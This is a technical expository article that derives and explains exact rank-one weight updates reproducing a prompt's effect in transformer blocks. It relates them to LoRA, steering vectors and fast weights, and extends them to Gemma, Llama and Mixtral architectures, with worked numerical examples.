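# Rewriting the effect of a prompt as an equivalent low-rank weight update

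## What a prompt changes and what a weight update changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on the text it receives, called its prompt or context, and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Changing either can change the model's behaviour. With in-context learning, a model adapts to examples or instructions in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, given "sea → mer, bread → pain, milk →", a capable model continues with "lait". Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes the desired outputs more probable. The fine-tuned model keeps these changes for every later prompt, with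 or without the examples.

Some recent results translate the effect of a prompt into a change in a model's weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a given token, a transformer produces the same output if the context is removed and the weights are slightly altered. Other researchers start from context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to match its own outputs with the prompt. To avoid repeating that training for each new text, they build hypernetworks, which are networks that generate weights for another network. In this case, the hypernetwork generates a small weight change that stands in for a document or a task description. These results do not establish that prompting and fine-tuning work by the same mechanism, which depends on where in the network each of them acts and on what "equivalent" means.

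### One token's path through a transformer block

The last arrow in the translation prompt is the query token, the token whose output the model is computing, and everything before it is context. The model first looks up a vector for the arrow, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and then passes it through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has two parts, attention and a feedforward network, which is usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

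Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the computation. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (Every token has a query vector, not only the query token.) The attention layer takes the dot product of the arrow's query vector with the key vector of every token up to and including the arrow, giving one score per token. A function called softmax sharpens the scores and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If the weight on "mer" is large, the value vector of "mer" dominates. Models run many of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results.

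A residual connection then adds the attention output to the arrow's own vector, so that the vector accumulates information and nothing overwrites it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, describes the whole stack in this way: each block's output joins an ongoing representation, the residual stream. Finally the MLP transforms the resulting vector, and a second residual connection adds the MLP's output too. Write $x$ for the arrow's vector as it enters the block and $C$ for the context. In the notation of Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, the vector that reaches the MLP is $v_C$, and the block computes

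$$v_C = x + \mathrm{Attn}(C, x), \qquad \text{output} = v_C + \mathrm{MLP}(v_C).$$

In its simplest form, the MLP consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix, $W$, multiplies the incoming vector, the non-linear function acts on each resulting number separately, and the second matrix maps the result back to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays an interpretation in which each row of $W$ (a column in the paper's notation) detects a pattern. The better the incoming vector matches that pattern, the more the second matrix adds of a corresponding stored vector to the output. Most models also rescale the vector before each part of the block to keep training stable. The rescaling uses one token's vector at a time, so it carries nothing from one position to another.

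*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in its formal description of the architecture that the feedforward network (the MLP) processes each position independently, and that only the attention heads take in vectors from preceding positions. The translation examples can therefore affect the MLP's work on the arrow, the query token, only by changing the vector that attention and the residual connection deliver to it. Call this vector $v_C$ when the examples are present and $v$ when they are absent. The difference $\delta = v_C - v$ is the context vector, which equals the attention output at the query token with the context minus the attention output without it. If two prompts with nothing in common produced the same $v_C$, the MLP would return the same result for both.

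This holds block by block. In the first block, the arrow's own vector $x$ is the same with or without the examples. From the second block on, $x$ differs because the examples have already influenced the first block's output through that block's attention.

Fine-tuning acts somewhere else. It replaces the matrix $W$ by $W + \Delta W$ and can do the same to any other matrix in the network. Side by side, the first multiplication inside the MLP becomes

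$$\text{with the prompt: } W(v + \delta), \qquad \text{with the weight update: } (W + \Delta W)\,v.$$

A prompt moves the vector and leaves the matrix alone; a weight update moves the matrix. For one particular $v$ it is not hard to find a $\Delta W$ that makes the two products agree, and a very simple matrix, one of rank one, is enough. (The block also adds $v_C$ directly to its output, around the MLP, so an exact match needs a further small correction. Dherin and colleagues make it by changing a bias, a fixed vector that the block adds at the end.)

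The context vector $\delta$ is specific to one token in one context. A different token after the same examples has a different query vector, so its attention weights and $\delta$ also differ. But once the update $\Delta W$ is added to a weight matrix, it multiplies every input to that matrix, at every position in every text.

### Rank and LoRA adapters

Rank measures how much independent structure a matrix has. The simplest non-zero matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, called an outer product:

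$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6 & 8\\3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The four entries of the matrix on the right can't all be chosen independently, because the top row is twice the bottom one. Multiplying this matrix by the vector $(3, 4)$ gives $(50, 25)$, and multiplying it by $(4, -3)$, which is at right angles to $(3, 4)$, gives zero. The output is always a multiple of $(2, 1)$. The output of a rank-one matrix thus depends only on the input's component along one direction, and it always lies along one direction. The rank of a larger matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4,096.

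Low rank became important in fine-tuning for reasons of cost. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, produces another 175 billion numbers to store for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank even where the weight matrices themselves do not. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction in the form of two thin matrices:

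$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA.$$

A LoRA adapter is a pair of matrices, $B$ and $A$. For a square weight matrix of width $d$, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, so their product is $d \times d$ but has rank at most $r$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

A low-rank update trains far fewer parameters than an update to the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, and takes a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 1/256 of the full matrix's 16.8 million or so. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. With a rank of four and adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, they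 cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An adapter is still an ordinary weight update. Hu and colleagues point out that $W_0$ and $BA$ multiply the same input, so one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ before deployment, and the model then runs exactly as fast as it did without the adapter. One can later subtract $BA$ and add a different adapter. An adapter can be as small and as easy to swap as a prompt, but it acts on every token.

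The matrices that reproduce a prompt's effect and the matrices that LoRA trains both have low rank, but this similarity is easy to overstate. LoRA's updates have low rank because its designers imposed it. Their original experiments also adapted attention matrices and left the MLPs frozen, whereas the update that Dherin and colleagues derive changes the MLP's weights.

Irie and Gershman trace the idea that attention amounts to a temporary change of weights back to the 1980s, when Christoph von der Malsburg, and Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, proposed networks whose effective weights combine a slowly changing part and a fast one. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber made the fast changes learned: a slow network, trained by gradient descent, writes them into the weights of a second network as the input arrives. Irie and Gershman regard "hypernetwork" as a later name for the same core idea.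 In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that these systems are formally equivalent to attention in a simplified, linear form. Without softmax, attention multiplies the query vector by all the stored keys and then by all the stored values. Matrix products can be regrouped, so one can multiply the values by the keys first. This gives a single matrix, the sum of one outer product per earlier token, which acts on the query just as a weight matrix would. Softmax prevents this regrouping, so the result does not carry over directly to the attention in most language models. The 2021 result also places the temporary weights inside the attention layer, whereas the newer results place them in the MLP.

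### What "equivalent" can mean

The claim that a prompt is equivalent to a weight update can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The weakest form of equivalence is equal output for one query token. For fixed translation examples and a fixed arrow, some change to the weights, called a token patch, gives the same output at the arrow with the examples removed. Dherin and colleagues prove this claim. They define "functionally equivalent" as identical in output and add that the hardware never runs the computation with altered weights, so the patch accurately describes the result of the forward pass but not how the machine computed it.

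A stronger claim is that one fixed change to the weights reproduces the prompt's effect for every query. A single change meant to do this is called a static patch. Deleting the prompt while keeping its effect requires something close to this, and a separate token patch for each query does not provide it. An example with a single number in place of the matrix shows why. Suppose the weight is 2 and the prompt adds 1 to each input. A query of 1 then gives 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and a weight of 4 gives the same result without the prompt. A query of 3 gives 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 with the prompt, but a weight of 4 gives 12 without it. Matching this second result takes a weight of 8/3, so no single weight works for both queries. A full-size matrix has far more freedom and can match many queries at once, so this example does not settle what happens in a real model. However, Dherin and colleagues take their formula's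 dependence on the query token as a sign that, for transformer blocks in general, no single fixed update represents the context exactly.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for training. They separate context distillation on a single query, which they warn can overfit, from distillation on many queries about the same context, and they count only the second as internalising the context. They name safety and alignment prompts among the prime candidates for internalisation. The distinction matters there because a developer who moves a safety instruction from the prompt into the weights needs it to hold for requests that nobody tried during training.

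The third claim is that the two interventions share a mechanism, meaning they act through the same internal components and intermediate representations, so that disabling those components removes both effects. Equal outputs do not establish this, even if they hold for every possible query. In linear attention, for example, one version of the computation keeps a list of keys and values that grows with every token, and another keeps a single matrix of fixed size, but their outputs are always equal. An experimenter can delete one token's entry from the list, but the matrix contains only the sum of all the entries, so it has no separate part to remove.

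Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates produce the same output for a single query token. In theory, the final layer alone could absorb the effect of the whole context, but they prefer to spread the change over all the layers. These updates cannot all describe how the unmodified model processed the prompt.

A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee equal output. A prompt and a LoRA adapter could both work through the same few attention heads but affect them to different degrees, and so produce different answers. The claim that they share a mechanism is the strongest of the three about the model's internals, and testing it requires measuring those internals and intervening on them.

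## The exact rank-one update for one transformer block

For a single query token, the weight change that replaces a context has a short formula. Dherin and colleagues at Google Research published it in July 2025 and have since revised the paper heavily. The first version showed by direct substitution that a particular rank-one change works. The latest version, from June 2026, adds the condition under which this change exists, proves that it is the smallest of its kind, and describes every other rank-one change that works.

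The theorem covers more than transformers. It requires a layer that turns a token's vector into an output vector, with or without a context, followed by a network that first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Attention followed by an MLP fits this description. So does a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary, followed by an MLP. The proof doesn't depend on softmax or the number of attention heads, and the prompt can be any text. Many earlier derivations of implicit weight updates held only for linear attention and for prompts made of input–output pairs.

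A user can also remove only part of the context, such as the examples but not the instruction before them, as long as the query token stays. The formula is the same, except that "without the context" then means "without the removed part". The derivation below removes the whole context.

### Deriving the patch

As before, $v$ and $v_C$ are the vectors that reach the MLP at the query token without and with the context, and $\delta = v_C - v$. The MLP first computes $Wv + b$, where $b$ is a bias. This result is the pre-activation, the input to the non-linear function. Let $f$ stand for everything the MLP does afterwards, so that

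$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = f(Wv + b).$$

With the context in place, the MLP returns $f(Wv_C + b)$. The token patch is a matrix $\Delta W$ that makes the MLP return the same thing when it receives only $v$. It is enough that the two first multiplications agree:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,v = W v_C.$$

Subtracting $Wv$ from both sides gives

$$\Delta W\, v = W(v_C - v) = W\delta.$$

Both $v$ and $W\delta$ are known vectors, and $\Delta W$ has to turn the first into the second. An outer product can do this. Suppose $\Delta W = p\,v^T$ for some column vector $p$. Then $\Delta W\,v = p\,(v^T v) = p\,|v|^2$, which equals $W\delta$ if $p = W\delta/|v|^2$. Hence

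$$\Delta W = \frac{W(v_C - v)\,v^T}{|v|^2}.$$

Substituting this back confirms it:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,v + b = Wv + W\delta\,\frac{v^T v}{|v|^2} + b = Wv + W\delta + b = Wv_C + b.$$

Since $f$ receives the same input in both cases, it returns the same output. The argument is exact and holds for any $f$, however many layers it has.

The only condition is that $v$ is not the zero vector. The formula divides by $|v|^2$, and if $v$ were zero, no change to $W$ could have any effect, because every matrix sends the zero vector to zero. In practice, a vector of several thousand activations is very unlikely to be exactly zero.

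The formula also contains $v_C$, so computing the patch requires first running the model with the context. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present such patches as a way to describe what a context does to a token, not as a way to reduce the computation needed to run a model.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_C = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

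The context vector is $\delta = (1, 0)$, so $W\delta = (1, 0)$, and $|v|^2 = 2$. The patch and the patched matrix are

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the first multiplication gives $Wv_C = (2, 2)$. Without the context, the patched matrix gives $(1.5 + 0.5,\ 2) = (2, 2)$, while the original matrix gives $(1, 2)$.

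### Why the rank is always one

The context behind $v_C$ could be five words or an entire book, and the patch would still have rank one. Whatever its length, the context reaches the MLP only through one vector at the query token. To replace the context at that token, the patch has to satisfy one equation, $\Delta W\,v = W\delta$, and one outer product is enough for that. (If $W\delta$ happens to be zero, the patch is the zero matrix.)

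The content of the context doesn't affect the rank either, because a rank-one change to a matrix can make it send any given non-zero vector to any output. A page of random characters has a rank-one patch, just as a set of carefully chosen examples does. The low rank therefore doesn't indicate that the task in the prompt is simple or that the model has found a compact rule in the examples.

Innocenti and Achour (2025) make this generality explicit in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They write the patch as $W(g - f)f^T/|f|^2$, where $f$ and $g$ are now the full inputs to the MLP without and with the context, and note that it has rank one whatever $f$ and $g$ are. They then extend the result from the last token to every position in the sequence. The patched block still receives only the query token, but its output matches what the original block computed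 at some other position, whether or not the two tokens are related. In the translation prompt, their theorem means that a block that receives only the last arrow can return the output that the original block computed at "mer", given a rank-one change to $W$ and a change to a bias.

All the information that the patch retains about the removed context is in the column factor $W\delta$. The row factor, $v^T/|v|^2$, comes from the run without the context and contains nothing about the removed text. The column factor has the same number of entries whether the context is a sentence or a book, and it can't hold more information than the single vector $\delta$.

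### Matching the input to the MLP

The derivation matched the pre-activation, which is sufficient for equal output but not always necessary. Suppose $f$ begins with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one entry of the pre-activation is −1 without the context and −5 with it, ReLU returns zero both times. Equal output then requires no change to the corresponding row of $W$, whereas matching the pre-activation requires shifting that entry by −4.

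Dherin and colleagues nevertheless require the pre-activations to match, which has several advantages. The patch does not depend on $f$, so the same formula works for every network. The requirement becomes the linear equation $\Delta W\,v = W\delta$, and the proof that there is a unique smallest solution relies on this linearity. Matching only the output would give a non-linear condition that differs between networks. Matching the pre-activations also keeps all the activations inside the MLP the same as they were with the context, whereas a patch that matched only the output could change them.

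This last point brings the patch somewhat closer to the original computation than equal outputs alone would. The similarity is limited because the attention layer in the patched block no longer has any context to read. The result of that reading is built into the next matrix instead of being recomputed.

Among all matrices that match the pre-activation, the patch has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dherin and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint. There is also a geometric argument. Let $M$ be any other solution, so that $Mv = W\delta$, and let $N = M - \Delta W$. Then $Nv = 0$, which means that every row of $N$ is at right angles to $v$. Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $v^T$. By Pythagoras' theorem, applied row by row,

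$$\|M\|_F^2 = \|\Delta W\|_F^2 + \|N\|_F^2.$$

Any departure from $\Delta W$ therefore increases the norm. The minimal norm is $|W\delta|/|v|$, about 0.71 in the example. It grows with the size of the shift that the context causes and shrinks as $v$ gets longer. $\Delta W$ is minimal only among patches that match the pre-activation. As the ReLU case shows, a smaller patch may give the same output.

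The same structure explains why the patch leaves some inputs alone. For any vector $u$,

$$(W + \Delta W)\,u = Wu + \frac{v^T u}{|v|^2}\,W\delta.$$

If $u$ is orthogonal to $v$, then $v^T u = 0$ and the second term vanishes. Dherin and colleagues call the update "conservative" for this reason. But two vectors that reach an MLP in a real model will rarely be exactly orthogonal, even though the directions orthogonal to $v$ span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions when the vectors have 4,096 entries. For most other inputs, the patched matrix therefore adds a multiple of $W\delta$ that depends on the input's overlap with $v$.

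### The other rank-one solutions

If one drops the demand for the smallest norm, many rank-one patches match the pre-activation. Dherin and colleagues show (in their Proposition B.2) that these are exactly the matrices

$$\Delta' = \frac{W\delta\,w^T}{w^T v},$$

where $w$ is any vector with $w^T v \neq 0$. The proof takes only a few steps. A rank-one matrix has the form $p\,q^T$, and applying it to $v$ gives $p\,(q^T v)$. For this to equal $W\delta$, the column $p$ must be a multiple of $W\delta$, while $q$ can point anywhere as long as it is not orthogonal to $v$. The norm of such a patch is $|W\delta|\,|w|/|w^T v|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^T v|$ is at most $|w|\,|v|$, with equality only when $w$ is parallel to $v$, and choosing $w = v$ gives back the minimal patch.

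In the worked example, $w = (1, 0)$ gives

$$\Delta' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix also maps $v = (1, 1)$ to $W\delta = (1, 0)$, so it has the same effect for this query. Its norm is 1, compared with 0.71 for the minimal patch.

So the context determines what a rank-one patch adds, up to scale, but not which inputs it affects. Those depend on $w$, and choosing $w = v$ is a sensible convention. Patches of higher rank leave even more freedom, since one can add any matrix $N$ with $Nv = 0$. Dherin and colleagues consider this unnatural because it usually raises the rank and requires an arbitrary choice of $N$. Goldwaser and colleagues also prefer rank-one patches, as the most minimal change to a matrix and the easiest to interpret. These are good reasons to choose one description over another, but not evidence that the model computes anything of this form.

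### The residual connection and the bias patch

The matrix patch corrects only the MLP's output, not the vector that the residual connection adds to it. With the patched matrix and no context, the block returns $v + \mathrm{MLP}(v_C)$, which falls short of the original output by exactly $\delta$. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add $\delta$ to the bias $b'$ at the end of the MLP:

$$v + \mathrm{MLP}(v_C) + \delta = v_C + \mathrm{MLP}(v_C).$$

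Continuing the example, suppose the rest of the MLP is a ReLU followed by an identity matrix, with all biases zero. With the context, the block returns $(2, 1) + (2, 2) = (4, 3)$. With only the matrix patch, it returns $(1, 1) + (2, 2) = (3, 3)$, and adding the bias patch of $(1, 0)$ gives $(4, 3)$.

In the first version of the theorem, the formula for a block with a residual connection passed only the attention layer's output to the MLP, but in a standard transformer the MLP receives that output plus the token's vector $x$. Innocenti and Achour pointed this out and derived the patch for the standard arrangement. In the latest version, Dherin and colleagues define $v$ and $v_C$ so that both include $x$. Blocks with normalisation steps or gated MLPs need further adjustments. Many current models also have no bias to change, so Goldwaser and colleagues put the correction into other weights.

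Goldwaser and colleagues prove as a lemma that a bias at the end of a function can produce any desired change in its output. For one query token, then, a bias alone could reproduce the context's effect on the block's output. In the example, the unpatched block without the context returns $(1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3)$. Adding a bias of $(2, 0)$ gives the correct output, $(4, 3)$, without changing $W$. The rank-one matrix is necessary only because Dherin and colleagues also want the activations inside the MLP to match. If "equivalent" means only equal output at one token, one could also describe the prompt's effect on the block as an added vector.

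A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its answers more polite. Researchers commonly compute it by running the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and averaging the differences between the activations. The bias patch also adds a vector, in this case to the block's output. Dherin and colleagues describe the patch as functionally equivalent to adding an activation task vector, which researchers extract from a model's activations to represent the task in a prompt.

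The difference is that $\delta$ belongs to one query token, whereas a steering vector stays the same for all of them. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, connect the two by averaging. Given context vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ from $n$ examples, the single vector with the smallest total squared distance to all of them is their mean,

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

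The paper takes this as a justification for the averaging recipe. It explains why the mean is a reasonable choice if a single vector must be used, but the mean only approximates the bias patch that is exact for each token. How good the approximation is depends on how widely the $\delta_i$ scatter around the mean, which the formula does not determine.

### One patch for each query token

The matrix patch is just as specific to its token, even in a case where the context has the same effect on every query. Take a second query with $v' = (1, -1)$, and let the context shift it by the same $\delta = (1, 0)$. With the context, the first multiplication gives

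$$W(v' + \delta) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix that worked for the first query gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,v' = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is also what the original $W$ gives without the context, because the second query is orthogonal to the first and the patch has no effect on it. Leaving orthogonal inputs unchanged makes the update conservative, but it also causes the failure here. The patch should change the output for another query about the same context, but it can't distinguish that query from an unrelated input that it should leave alone.

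In general, a patch built for $v$ and $\delta$ is also right for a query with vectors $v'$ and $\delta'$ only if

$$W\delta' = \frac{v^T v'}{|v|^2}\,W\delta.$$

If the two shifts are equal and $W\delta$ is not zero, this requires $v^T v' = |v|^2$. In a real transformer, the shifts usually differ too. The latest version of the paper therefore writes the patch as $\Delta_x W$, where $x$ is the query token.

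The larger patch from the previous example, with $w = (1, 0)$, does better on these two queries. Adding it to $W$ gives a matrix that doubles every vector, so it correctly sends $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(2, -2)$. It fails on a third query, $(3, 1)$, with the same shift, giving $(6, 2)$ instead of $(4, 2)$. Still, the patch with the smallest norm for one query is not necessarily the best one to reuse, so finding a static patch requires considering many queries at once.

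The dependence on the query token matters as soon as a model writes more than one token. Dherin and colleagues listed the theorem's restriction to the first generated token as a limitation in their first version. That token then becomes the next query token, with its own $v$ and $\delta$, so the old patch no longer applies. Reproducing a hundred-token answer exactly therefore takes a hundred patches for this one block, each computed from a run that still includes the context. Mazzawi and colleagues consider such patches impractical for durable storage.

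## Exact updates for whole language models, and numerical checks

The formula for a single block assumes a simple MLP that ends in a bias. Current language models stack dozens of blocks, normalise vectors inside each one, split the MLP's first matrix in two and often have no biases. Innocenti and Achour extended the exact patch to normalised blocks in December 2025. In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Goldwaser and colleagues extended it to whole models without biases and tested it on two families of language models.

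### Normalisation, and one patch per position

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the usual arrangement, called pre-LayerNorm, the MLP receives a normalised copy of the vector while the residual connection carries the original past the MLP. A context therefore makes two different changes. It changes the MLP's input from $\mathrm{LN}(v)$ to $\mathrm{LN}(v_C)$, and it changes the vector on the residual path from $v$ to $v_C$. Innocenti and Achour use the matrix patch for the first change and the bias patch for the second. For the query token, their updates are

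$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(\mathrm{LN}(v_C)-\mathrm{LN}(v)\big)\,\mathrm{LN}(v)^T}{|\mathrm{LN}(v)|^2},\qquad \Delta b' = v_C - v = \delta.$$

Normalisation is non-linear, so the difference in the numerator does not simplify to a function of $\delta$ alone. The formula is less tidy but still exact, because the derivation needs only the two vectors that $W$ multiplies.

Innocenti and Achour's extension to other positions needs a separate patch for each position. In the translation prompt, the patch that reproduces the output at "mer" differs from the patch for "pain". All the patches have the same row factor because the patched block always receives the same token, the last arrow. Innocenti and Achour stack the patches for all $N$ positions into one tall matrix and show that it still has rank one.

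This tall matrix multiplies one vector and returns $N$ different results, whereas a transformer multiplies $N$ different vectors by the same $W$. The tall matrix is therefore not a single patch that works for the whole sequence. If each position kept its own token as input, the row factors would differ and the stack would generally have a higher rank.

Innocenti and Achour also compared the directions of the patches in a small transformer by flattening each patch into a vector and computing the cosine similarity between pairs. The pattern of similarities between positions looked much the same in every block, but the last token's patches had no consistent relation across blocks. Patches within a block share a row factor, so their cosine similarity compares only their column factors, which are the changes they make to the pre-activation.

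### A Gemma block, which has no biases

Gemma is a family of language models that Google develops and releases with their weights. Its MLP differs from the simple one in several ways. It normalises with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The normalised vector $z$ goes to two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. The MLP applies a non-linear function to the first product and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the second product. A third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, maps this back to the original length. Finally, a second RMSNorm rescales the result to a vector $h$ whose root mean square is one, and multiplies it entry by entry by a learned scale $m$. With the context, the block returns

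$$v_C + m \odot h,$$

where $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication and $h$ is computed from the normalised vector $z_C$.

Since there is no bias to absorb $\delta$, Goldwaser and colleagues change the scale $m$ instead. Their three updates are

$$\Delta W_{\text{gate}} = \frac{W_{\text{gate}}(z_C - z)\,z^T}{|z|^2},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{up}} = \frac{W_{\text{up}}(z_C - z)\,z^T}{|z|^2},\qquad \Delta m = (v_C - v) \oslash h,$$

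where $\oslash$ is entry-by-entry division. The first two are the familiar rank-one patch, applied to each matrix that multiplies the MLP's input. They make both products the same as they were with the context, so the patched MLP arrives at the same $h$. The third update then restores the vector on the residual path:

$$v + (m + \Delta m)\odot h = v + m \odot h + (v_C - v) = v_C + m\odot h.$$

The condition for an exact match is stricter here than for the simple MLP, where the input only had to be a nonzero vector. No entry of $h$ may be zero, because multiplying zero by a different scale still gives zero, and entries close to zero can require very large changes to the scale. Suppose that $m = (1, 1)$, $\delta = (0.7, 0.7)$ and $h$ is about $(1.414, 0.001)$. The patched scale has to turn $h$ into $(2.114, 0.701)$, so its first entry grows from 1 to about 1.5, while its second grows from 1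 to 701.

The change to $m$ also means that describing a context as a rank-one update is only partly accurate. Multiplying entry by entry by $m$ is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix with $m$ on its diagonal. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its non-zero entries, so $\Delta m$, written as a diagonal matrix, will usually have full rank. In a Gemma block patched this way, the changes to the gate and up matrices have rank one, but the complete update does not.

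### From one block to the whole model

The first block of a model receives the query token's initial vector, which is the same with or without a context. Once patched, this block gives the same output without the context as the original block gives with it. The second block therefore receives the same vector in both models, and the single-block theorem applies again. Repeating this step up to the last block gives a set of patches that reproduces the original model's final output, provided that the non-zero conditions hold in every block. Goldwaser and colleagues prove this by induction for Gemma, and the latest version of the paper by Dherin and colleagues contains a similar induction for blocks with biases.

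Dherin and colleagues describe their blocks as pre-LayerNorm, but their formula normalises after each residual addition, as the original 2017 transformer did. The patches make the two sums equal before normalisation, so the normalised results are equal too, and the proof is unaffected. However, the theorem as written covers an older arrangement than the one in most current models.

From the second block on, $v$ already reflects everything the context contributed in the blocks below, because their patches restored it. It therefore differs from the vector that the original model would compute if a user deleted the context. It lacks only what attention in the current block would have added from the earlier tokens. With the whole context removed, the query token can attend only to itself. Softmax turns a single score into a weight of one, so each attention head returns the token's own value vector,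 whatever its query and key vectors are.

The proof leads directly to a two-pass algorithm. The first pass runs the original model with the full context and records the output of every block as a target. It also supplies $v_C$, $z_C$ and $h$ for the formulas. The second pass starts from the query token alone. At each block, the algorithm computes the patch that makes the block map its current input to the recorded target, applies the patch and runs the block. It then passes the patched block's actual output to the next block. The next patch can correct any small rounding error in this output, because the algorithm computes each patch to match a target from the first pass.

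As with a single block, computing the patches requires first running the model with the context. Generating text means repeating both passes for every token, with the prompt and all the tokens generated so far as the context. Goldwaser and colleagues warn against keeping one token's patch while the model generates text freely, because the attention values of the new tokens would disrupt the match. For this reason, Mazzawi and colleagues look for reusable approximate patches.

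### Controllability

The Gemma proof makes two separate corrections, one to what enters the MLP and one to what leaves the block. Goldwaser and colleagues turn each into a general property. A function $f$ with parameters $\theta$ is input-controllable if, for any non-zero inputs $z$ and $z + \Delta z$, some change to the parameters makes $f$ return for $z$ what it originally returned for $z + \Delta z$:

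$$f(z;\ \theta + \Delta\theta) = f(z + \Delta z;\ \theta).$$

A function $g$ is output-controllable if, for any fixed non-zero input $y$ and any vector $\Delta y$, some change to the parameters adds exactly $\Delta y$ to the output:

$$g(y;\ \theta + \Delta\theta) = g(y;\ \theta) + \Delta y.$$

The unified theorem states that a block computing $v_C + g(f(v_C))$ has an exact patch if $f$ is input-controllable, $g$ is output-controllable and the relevant activations are not zero. The proof follows the same two steps as before. A change to $f$ makes its output match the output with the context, and a change to $g$ then adds the missing $\delta$.

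The rank-one formula shows that any MLP that begins by multiplying its input by one or more matrices is input-controllable, even if a normalisation step precedes those matrices. Architectures differ mainly in which parameter can absorb $\delta$.

| Kind of block | Parameter that absorbs $\delta$ | Required change | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Final bias $b'$ | Add $\delta$ | None |
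| Llama, Falcon | Final matrix $W'$ | Add $\delta\,y^T/\lvert y\rvert^2$, where $y$ is the vector that $W'$ multiplies | $y \neq 0$ |
| Gemma | Output scale $m$ | Add $\delta \oslash h$ | No entry of $h$ is zero |
| Mixtral | Output parameters of every active expert | Make each expert add $\delta/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the router's weights | $S \neq 0$, and each expert is output-controllable |
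| GPT-J | Output parameters of the MLP | Make the MLP add $\delta$ | The MLP's outer function is output-controllable |

In a Llama block, the correction for the residual path is a rank-one change to a matrix. The complete update is then three rank-one patches, one each to the gate, up and down matrices, and involves no division by individual entries.

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each block contains several MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token and computes a weighted sum of their outputs. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, then $S = 1$ and each expert must add $\delta$ to its output for the weighted sum to change by $\delta$. The router receives the same input as the experts, so it also needs a patch to choose the same experts without the context. If the router is a matrix applied to that input, the usual rank-one formula gives the patch.

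In GPT-J, attention and the MLP process the block's input in parallel. The MLP therefore never receives the output of attention in the same block, and its first matrix needs no patch. The patched MLP has to add $\delta$ to the block's output even though the original MLP did not help produce $\delta$.

Goldwaser and colleagues also prove that an exact patch is impossible in general when a block ends with an RMSNorm whose scale is fixed, because output controllability fails. If every entry of the scale is one, the normalised 4,096-entry output of an MLP always has length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Changing the earlier weights can therefore move it by at most 128, the diameter of a sphere of radius 64. Attention has no such limit, because scaling up the weights that produce its output can make $\delta$ arbitrarily long.

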